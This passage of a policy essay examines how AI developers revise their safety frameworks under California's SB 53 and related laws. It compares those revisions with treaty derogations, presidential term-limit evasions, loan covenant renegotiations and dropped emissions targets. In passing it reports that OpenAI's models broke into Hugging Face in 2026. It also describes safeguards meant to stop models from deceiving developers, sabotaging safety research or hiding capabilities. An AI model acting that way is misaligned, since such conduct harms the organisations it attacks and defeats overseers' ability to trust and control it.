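Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation depending on its severity. Legislators cut this limit from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher considers it too low to deter anyone and notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in under half an hour. However, the law makes violations easier to detect. Developers may not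 retaliate against employees responsible for managing serious risks who report a violation to the Attorney General, and they must give those employees an anonymous internal channel.

### The European Union and New York

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to maintain a safety and security framework, record updates in a changelog, and send each update to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The AI Office can therefore follow changes that the public cannot. OpenAI, for example, publishes only a summary of the framework it keeps under the Code.

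From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the New York law and one in Illinois as stronger than California's.

### Why an indifferent company now has a reason to amend

The argument from revision begins with the premise that a company can ignore an empty promise at no cost. SB 53 makes that premise false for any promise in a framework that the law covers:

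1. Suppose that a company does not care about one of its promises, and neither do its staff, customers or critics. Before 2026 it could ignore the promise and had no reason to amend it.
2. Since January 2026, ignoring the promise has been unlawful, and the company risks a penalty.
3. Amending the promise is still lawful if the company publishes the new text and a justification.
4. If amending costs less than the expected penalty, the company amends.
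5. An observer now sees the same public revision from this company as from one that had taken its promise seriously.

A small fine is enough to make a company amend a promise it would otherwise have ignored. Suppose that keeping the promise would lose the company $100 million in delayed sales, that the state has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a breach and fining the company $1 million, and that an amendment takes $200,000 of staff time. The company expects to lose $300,000 by ignoring the promise, so it amends. Raising the fine would not make the company keep the promise, because it could still amend for $200,000. The legal duty can therefore change how a company abandons a promise without making the company more likely to keep it.

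The calculation changes if an amendment brings heavy criticism, as version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did. A company that expected an amendment to do $50 million of damage to its reputation would not make it just to avoid a $1 million fine. A revision that draws heavy criticism is therefore still evidence that the company was worried about something other than the fine, though that could be the damage to its reputation from being accused of breaking the law.

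The law also makes a company's choice to leave a strict promise unchanged more informative. Before 2026, a company could leave a neglected promise in its framework without harm. Such a promise is now a liability, and a company that reviews its framework every year and keeps the promise has passed up several easy chances to remove it. This is modest evidence that the company intends to comply, at least while no model is near the threshold.

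### Revisions before and after the duty began

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect three months later. Companies could therefore remove promises before they became enforceable.

| Date of revision | Legal position in California | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before 29 September 2025 | No duty to publish or follow a framework | OpenAI's version 2; Anthropic's versions 2.0 to 2.2 |
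| 29 September to 31 December 2025 | Law signed but not yet in force | xAI's December 2025 version |
| From 1 January 2026 | Developer must follow its framework and justify material changes | Meta's version 2; Google DeepMind's version 3.1; xAI's June 2026 version |

The earliest revisions are better evidence about the promises themselves, because SB 53 could not yet have penalised a breach. Later revisions need more caution, unless the developer has a separate document for legal purposes. Microsoft cited regulation as its reason for promising fewer discussions of its framework. Some revisions made before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 may also reflect regulation, because the EU published its Code in July 2025 and a developer might have revised its framework to fit it.

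xAI comes closest to the hypothetical company that first ignores a promise and then amends it. In August 2025 it adopted the rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. Gallagher reports that a week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, it removed the limit.

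That order of events fits the legal explanation, but one company's history is not enough to establish it. The replacement wording, about "systemic risk acceptance criteria", closely resembles the language OpenAI uses to comply with the EU Code, so European rules are at least as likely a cause as Californian ones. xAI also does not seem to have been very worried about SB 53. Zhu found no account of what xAI changed in June, yet if xAI uses this document to comply with SB 53, it had to publish a justification for any material change.

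### An older legal reason to amend openly

Even before SB 53, an American company could get into legal trouble by describing safety practices that it no longer followed. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines these as material representations, omissions or practices that are "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances". They are material if they are likely to affect what the consumer does about a product.

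A hospital might choose a developer's model partly because the developer advertises four weeks of outside testing. If the developer then secretly stops the testing, it may have deceived the hospital, whereas announcing the change would let later customers know about it before they buy.

An amendment does not always solve the problem. Oliver Habryka's analogy is a website that changes its privacy policy and then sends a user's messages to strangers. A case that the Commission settled in 2004 closely resembles it. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It began renting the information to marketers, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The Commission objected that Gateway had applied the new policy to information it had collected under the old one. AI developers can more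 easily avoid this objection, because their frameworks mostly concern models they have not yet released.

Investors have similar protection. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 prohibits materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. A developer would take a legal risk by telling investors that it follows its framework when it does not. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because the investor would generally have to show that the company did not mean it at the time. Cautious wording, like that of Anthropic's non-binding Roadmap, also makes a challenge harder.

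Laws against deceiving customers or investors give developers a reason to amend promises they might otherwise have ignored, so even revisions from before 2026 may partly reflect fear of a lawsuit. A deception claim depends on the promise having been important enough to influence customers or investors, so a company that amends its framework because it fears such a claim evidently thinks that somebody believed the old text. An amendment made for fear of SB 53 reveals less about the promise, because a developer can be penalized under that law for ignoring a sentence that nobody outside the company has read.

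### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first reported accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classed as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework and therefore the law. Gallagher wrote her later account of the dispute for the Midas Project, so she is not a neutral source.

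The framework requires special safeguards for models with High cyber capabilities. They are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. Gallagher adds that OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

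OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model with High cyber capabilities could also work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, to conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

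The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not be sure of this, since an earlier, less capable model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy. The Midas Project also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

Several critics denied that the requirement was unclear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time. Gallagher writes that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found the wording unambiguous. But AI Lab Watch had been unsure how to read the same requirement when it reviewed the framework, before any company's compliance depended on the answer. That makes OpenAI's claim of ambiguity more credible, but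 it does not show that OpenAI's reading, which let it release the model, was the right one.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher, writing after 20 March, reported no ruling and noted that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released. OpenAI has announced a rewrite of the framework but does not appear to have published new wording for the disputed requirement.

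Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company write its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have amended the sentence before the release and published a justification within thirty days. It reinterpreted the sentence instead, perhaps because it sincerely believed that reading or because removing a safeguard just before releasing its first High cyber model would have attracted more criticism.

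Google did something similar that month, according to Gallagher. It had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that it had done more safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, but Google did not say so.

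After SB 53 took effect, companies could therefore still reinterpret a commitment instead of amending it, at least where the wording was loose. An open amendment is still some evidence that the commitment was binding, because the company gave up the chance to argue that the old text never applied. That evidence is weaker when the old text was clear, because the argument would have been less likely to succeed.

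### Separate documents for the law

A company can also reduce its legal exposure by choosing which document the law applies to. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, before any other major developer. The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls voluntary. When it announced the framework, Anthropic praised the law for preserving flexibility in how developers carry out their safety measures.

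Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much less detailed than the policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. She thinks Anthropic has put its detailed commitments in the policy, which the law does not enforce, and only vague ones in the legally enforceable framework. She predicts that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow.

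A more favourable explanation is that if a company can be fined for missing any target in a document, its lawyers will want to keep ambitious targets out of it, and the company can put them in a separate policy. OpenAI gave a similar reason in May 2026, when it introduced its Frontier Governance Framework for legal duties and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. But the law does not require two documents. METR (2025) drafted a template that combines the requirements of the EU Code and SB 53 with material that neither requires.

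Anthropic's SB 53 framework was a separate document from its main policy, so ignoring the policy's pause commitment in February 2026 would not automatically have violated the duty to comply with the framework. Fear of the penalty for violating that duty therefore cannot explain why Anthropic amended the policy openly. Karnofsky had also begun pressing for the change in February 2025, seven months before California enacted the law. This makes Version 3.0 better evidence that Anthropic worried about its employees, critics or reputation than it would have been if the policy were its legal framework.

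The law is still part of the explanation. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers a developer's "management of catastrophic risk" in general, so Anthropic could still have violated it by claiming to follow a policy it was ignoring. Deception law would also have applied. Both laws punish a company for misdescribing what it does, and a company can avoid that by amending its policy to match its conduct.

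Revisions to the compliance framework are harder to learn from. Anthropic must follow that document and justify material changes to it, so it has a legal reason to amend any commitment it does not intend to keep. Zhu found an itemised changelog describing four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the changes it reports.

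OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework had a practical effect within two months. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of them seemed to have met the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and asked whether OpenAI would put Critical safeguards in place before going further. In February, the Midas Project had treated a breach of the Preparedness Framework as a breach of SB 53. By July, however, OpenAI had designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under that law. In the new framework's section on safety mitigations, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures but does not commit to halting development at any particular tier. Calvin's complaint may have been just as strong on its merits, but the state would have had more difficulty bringing a case based on it.

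Gallagher wants an independent body to write minimum standards under government supervision, much as the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes accounting rules for American companies. A developer could then weaken its framework only as far as the minimum, and a promise at that level would bind it whether or not it agreed with the promise. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom she cites, argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its proposed changes cover monitoring and security while models are still in training or evaluation, but developers could still revise their frameworks as freely as before.

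## What treaties, constitutions and loan contracts show about amending instead of breaching

AI developers have revised their safety frameworks too few times to show whether companies are more likely to amend promises that bind them than promises that do not. Researchers have larger samples of others who could keep, break or change an inconvenient commitment: governments that suspend treaty rights, presidents who want to stay in office past their terms, borrowers close to a limit in a loan contract, and companies that promised to cut their emissions.

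### Governments that announce they are suspending rights

Some human rights treaties allow a government to derogate, or formally suspend certain rights, during an emergency. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the government must tell the UN secretary-general which rights it is suspending, why, and when the measures will end. It may go only as far as the emergency strictly requires, and may never suspend the bans on torture and slavery. A government could also lock up protesters without filing a notice. *Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) examines which governments file one.

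The study covered the Covenant and the European and American human rights conventions from 1977 to 2007. It used US State Department reports and other sources to identify 1,193 cases in which a member of at least one of these treaties faced an emergency, with each case covering one country in one year. Governments derogated in about 20 per cent of them.

Stable democracies were more likely to derogate than other countries, and so were countries whose courts could rule on the executive's actions. By the study's estimates, each feature roughly doubled the odds, and countries with both had nearly four times the odds of countries with neither. Elections alone may not raise the odds, because stable democracies with weak courts seemed no more likely to derogate than other countries with weak courts.

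Hafner-Burton and colleagues explain that a derogation gives a government time, because voters and judges are more patient with restrictions it describes as temporary and lawful. A government that nobody can hold to account has "little need" of this. A derogation notice might even draw attention to repression that the government could otherwise hide.

This gives the argument from revision moderate support, because the governments with most to fear from a breach were the most likely to use the formal procedure. Suppose that governments answerable to a court derogate in 25 per cent of emergencies and other governments in 14 per cent, which is about double the odds. An observer who starts out 50 per cent confident that a court can hold a government to account should become 64 per cent confident after seeing it derogate. Seeing no derogation in an emergency is much weaker evidence, and should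 lower that confidence only to 47 per cent.

The study also has limits as a test of the argument. Some of the governments that did not derogate may not have restricted any rights during the emergency, so they may not have been in breach. The measure of courts records whether they had the power to rule against the executive, not whether they used it. A derogation is also closer to invoking an escape clause than to amending a promise, because the treaty stays the same and the rights are supposed to return. By contrast, a developer that loosens its safety framework rarely says when it will restore the old wording.

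Some governments with little accountability also derogated, but they tended not to say which rights they were suspending or for how long, and to keep their derogations in place year after year. Stable democracies usually gave more detail. In August 1990, for instance, Turkey suspended several rights in ten south-eastern provinces. It lifted the restrictions in some of these provinces early the next year, and by May 1992 had restored all but one of the rights in the others. Readers of the notices could check the government's actions against them. The contents of a notice may therefore be better evidence than its existence, and the same is probably true of a developer's account of a revision.

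*Pandemic Pass?*, a later study of derogations from the Covenant, reports that those made during the COVID-19 pandemic did not fit the earlier finding that democracies derogate most. Guatemala filed 18 and Peru 17. This may be because so many governments were restricting movement and assembly at once that admitting to it was hardly embarrassing. If so, the cost model would predict the result, since a revision that carries almost no penalty is weak evidence of anything.

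### Presidents who amend a rule that everyone can check

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined 234 occasions since 2000, in 106 countries, on which a president's last permitted term was due to end. It found sixty attempts to get round the limit. None of the presidents openly ignored the constitution, though many of the attempts took place in countries with weak democratic institutions, where that might have been expected.

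| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Have the limit reinterpreted, usually by the courts | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Write a new constitution and start counting again | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

The treaty study suggests that governments skip the formalities when nobody can punish them, yet these presidents went to considerable trouble to follow the formalities. This is probably because a term limit is clear and a breach of it is impossible to hide. A government that jails a critic can deny that it has restricted free speech, but a president who is still in office a year after the final term ended can't deny breaching the term limit.

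China has both breached its constitution and amended it. Versteeg and colleagues note that the constitution guarantees free speech, which the government restricts anyway. But when the Communist Party wanted Xi Jinping to be able to stay beyond his second term, it had the two-term limit removed in 2018, by 2,958 votes to two. (Xi is not among the sixty, because his term had not yet run out.) Versteeg and colleagues think that modern authoritarian leaders depend on elections and legal forms to appear legitimate, and that an amendment gives them the strongest legal basis.

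In the cost model, the chance of detection is close to 100 per cent for a president who overstays their term, and much lower for one who quietly mistreats prisoners. AI developers' promises also differ in how easily a breach can be detected. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a report by a certain date, but only insiders could see how much computing power OpenAI gave its Superalignment team. If developers behave like governments, they will amend the promises that outsiders can check and neglect the others. Exact wording alone is not enough to make a developer amend a promise instead of neglecting it, since OpenAI's promise to test fine-tuned models was exact and the company apparently ignored it when few people were checking.

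The finding that nobody ignored the constitution depends partly on definitions. Versteeg and colleagues left out Eritrea because it never put its constitution into effect, which is arguably the most complete way of ignoring one. They also treat delaying an election as arguably respecting the constitution, although the president stays in office without a new mandate. Reclassifying a few cases would not change the overall picture. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, likewise found that presidents who overstayed had mostly amended or replaced the constitution. They recorded nine older cases, from 1870 to 1993, in which leaders ignored the limit, so the preference for legal methods seems to have grown stronger.

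Amending a term limit showed that a president cared about appearing lawful, but not that the limit could hold under pressure. All sixteen presidents who tried to abolish term limits succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen who asked for one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that the most powerful presidents asked for the most, so the limit restrained those who were already weak. In Rwanda, Paul Kagame's party had such control that almost 99 per cent of voters approved an exception that could keep him in office until 2034.

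Term limits that held usually did so because people fought for them. In Burkina Faso, protesters burned the parliament building. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba abandoned an amendment the day before it was due in parliament, once he realised that he might lose. Courts were much less help, as only Colombia's constitutional court stopped an attempt, and courts elsewhere helped presidents in 30 per cent of the successful ones. A president who chooses a public amendment accepts the risk of giving opponents something to organise against.

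### Borrowers who loosen a limit before they break it

A loan contract usually contains covenants, promises that restrict what the borrower may do until it repays the loan. Suppose a manufacturer has agreed to keep its debt below three times its annual earnings. Its debt is now 2.8 times earnings, and it wants to borrow enough to build a factory, which would raise the ratio to 3.3. Borrowing that much would violate the covenant and allow the lender to demand early repayment. So before borrowing, the manufacturer asks the lender to raise the limit to 3.5.

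Borrowers and lenders often seem to loosen a loan's terms before the borrower breaches them. Denis and Wang (2014), in *Debt covenant renegotiations and creditor control rights*, studied a large sample of renegotiated private loans from 1996 to 2011. They report that borrowers and lenders frequently changed covenants when the borrower had not violated any. Most of these changes relaxed the restrictions by economically large amounts. Whether the parties changed a particular covenant depended on how close the borrower was to the limit and on the borrower's business conditions and prospects.

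Borrowers would have no reason to ask permission to loosen a covenant they were about to break if the lender could do nothing about a violation. Their requests are a sign that covenants are more than a formality. Denis and Wang also found that renegotiations were strongly related to what borrowers did afterward. In *Two essays on financial contracting*, a dissertation that includes the same research, Wang concludes that the changes substantially influenced how companies invested and financed themselves. This suggests that the old limits had been holding them back.

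The relationship does not prove that the covenant had shaped the borrower's plans, since the manufacturer may have thought of the factory before looking at its loan contract. Even so, it could not have gone ahead without getting the lender's consent or violating the covenant. A violation would have hurt the company, so the limit mattered in at least the weakest sense.

Since both the limit and the borrower's prospects mattered, the same amendment probably often prevents a violation and updates a term in light of new information. The manufacturer's limit may be out of date because nobody foresaw the demand for its products, and a lender that raises it may be correcting a mistake as well as preventing a violation.

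Denis and Wang's approach suggests checking whether an AI company that loosens a promise then does what the old text ruled out. By this test, Anthropic's old rule about which models a Risk Report must cover had constrained the company slightly, because its next report used the new freedom. OpenAI's promise to test fine-tuned models apparently had not constrained OpenAI. A company that does the same things before and after loosening a promise probably did not feel constrained by it, unless it has not yet had occasion to use the new freedom.

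Whether a borrower renegotiates or breaches also depends on the type of limit. Wang (2017), in *Debt covenant design and creditor control rights*, looked at the most restrictive covenant in each contract. Tight limits on capital spending were more likely to lead to renegotiation, while tight covenants on performance, such as minimum earnings, were more likely to lead to violations. This is plausibly because a company decides how much to spend and can ask for permission first, but may not see a fall in earnings coming in time.

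Safety frameworks contain both kinds of promise. A company knows when it plans to release a model and can amend a testing requirement beforehand, but it has less control over when a model turns out to be dangerous. A company that has not amended its framework before a model crosses a threshold may not have foreseen the crossing, as may have happened to OpenAI with Astra.

### Emissions targets that disappear

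Corporate climate targets resemble safety frameworks more closely than covenants do, because a company sets its own targets and can change them without anyone's approval. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 per cent of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it bought.

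By 2021, 633 companies (61 per cent) had met their targets and 88 (8 per cent) had reported missing them. The other 320 (31 per cent) had stopped mentioning the target without disclosing the result. Most had stopped before 2020, so the pandemic cannot explain their silence. Where Jiang and colleagues could calculate the outcome from the company's own emissions data, 63 per cent of the unreported targets would have failed.

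Not all of these companies were hiding a failure. Some had replaced the 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year, and as a group they cut their emissions about as much as the companies that met their targets. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. When 2020 came, its financial statements did not mention the old target but included two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. The new targets may have been better, but the statements did not show whether the airline had kept its earlier promise.

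Companies that missed their targets suffered very little. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in their share prices, shareholder proposals, media sentiment or environmental scores from rating agencies. Yet media sentiment and environmental scores had improved after the companies announced the targets, and Jiang and colleagues call this an opportunity for a "free lunch".

This supports the first premise of the argument from revision, that a company can ignore an empty promise without consequences. Almost a third of these companies dropped a target, and most of those that missed one avoided drawing attention to it. Only 26 of the 78 available sustainability reports from companies that missed their targets acknowledged the failure. The twelve companies that issued press releases about their results had all met their targets.

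The companies may have avoided a penalty more because few people noticed the failures than because people forgave them. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. After articles headlined the failures, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by about 5.8 per cent relative to their expected performance, and FedEx's by 4.2 per cent. Both companies received shareholder proposals about the environment the following year. Two companies are far too few to establish a cause, but Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish companies that admit failing more than those that hide it.

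If that is right, it supports the premise that revising in public costs something, but it also gives companies a reason to prefer silence.

Regulation did not remove that reason. In countries that require companies to disclose environmental information, 34 per cent of the targets disappeared, compared with 22 per cent elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies in those countries may be under more pressure to succeed, which makes dropping a target more attractive than missing it. They also consider that companies in less regulated countries may have reported successes less reliably. Their first explanation matches the concern about SB 53, that a penalty for missing a promise can lead companies to withdraw it. Press coverage seemed to help more, as companies whose emissions received more of it met their targets more often and dropped them less often.

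### What changes when nobody can refuse

These comparisons are limited because an AI developer can amend its safety framework alone, whereas a borrower needs its lender's agreement and a president usually needs a large majority in parliament. This makes the framework easier to amend and limits what an observer can learn from an amendment.

Suppose again that complying with a promise would cost a company 100 and breaching it would cost 60, but that the company is now certain to lose the 60 if it breaches because the other side would notice. If the company needs the other side's consent to amend, the other side can demand almost 60 in return, perhaps as a fee or a higher interest rate. If the penalty for breach rises to 6,000, the other side can demand almost 100, because the company would rather pay that than comply. A harsher penalty therefore makes a negotiated promise more expensive to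 escape, whereas a developer that amends alone still pays only its own cost of revising, which was 10 in the earlier example.

A lender's consent is also a check on the quality of the change. The lender loses money if the borrower takes on too much debt and fails, so it has a reason to refuse a reckless request. When it agrees to relax a covenant, it presumably thinks the new limit is safe enough or that it is getting enough in return. The people a safety framework is meant to protect can't refuse a change in this way. Denis and Wang's findings show that a company can loosen a limit to avoid a breach even though the limit constrained it, and this should hold for AI developers too. But the findings give no reason to assume that a developer was sensible to loosen its limit, because nobody with an opposing interest had to accept the change.

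The presidents' failure rate does not apply to developers either. Fifteen of the forty attempts to amend a constitution failed, so a president who tried took a real risk. A developer's board might reject a revision, and employees might resign over it, but no outside body can vote it down. Developers are in much the same position as the strongest presidents, who amended the rules for appearances and got everything they asked for. A developer's amendment is therefore even poorer evidence of restraint under pressure than a president's.

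Treaty derogations come closer to what developers do, since a government can file the notice without anyone's approval, though others can challenge the derogation afterwards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Kingdom derogated from the ban on arbitrary detention to hold foreign terrorism suspects. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, and the European Court of Human Rights later held the derogation invalid because it applied only to foreigners. A developer's revision faces no comparable test under SB 53, which sets no minimum for the safeguards.

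The central finding about treaties requires only that someone can make trouble for a government that breaks the rules without giving notice, even if no court can strike down a notice. Employees, journalists and, since January 2026, California's Attorney General can do this to an AI company. The finding should therefore apply best to companies they watch closely and to promises whose breach they would notice.

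The climate findings need the least adjustment for consent, because companies set and dropped those targets without needing anyone else's agreement. They need more adjustment for public attention, since the media covered three of 88 missed targets, whereas the change to Anthropic's pause commitment made news around the world. Vanished climate targets are therefore a better guide to promises that few people follow, such as the 130 commitments in Zhu's collection that developers loosened without clearly announcing it.
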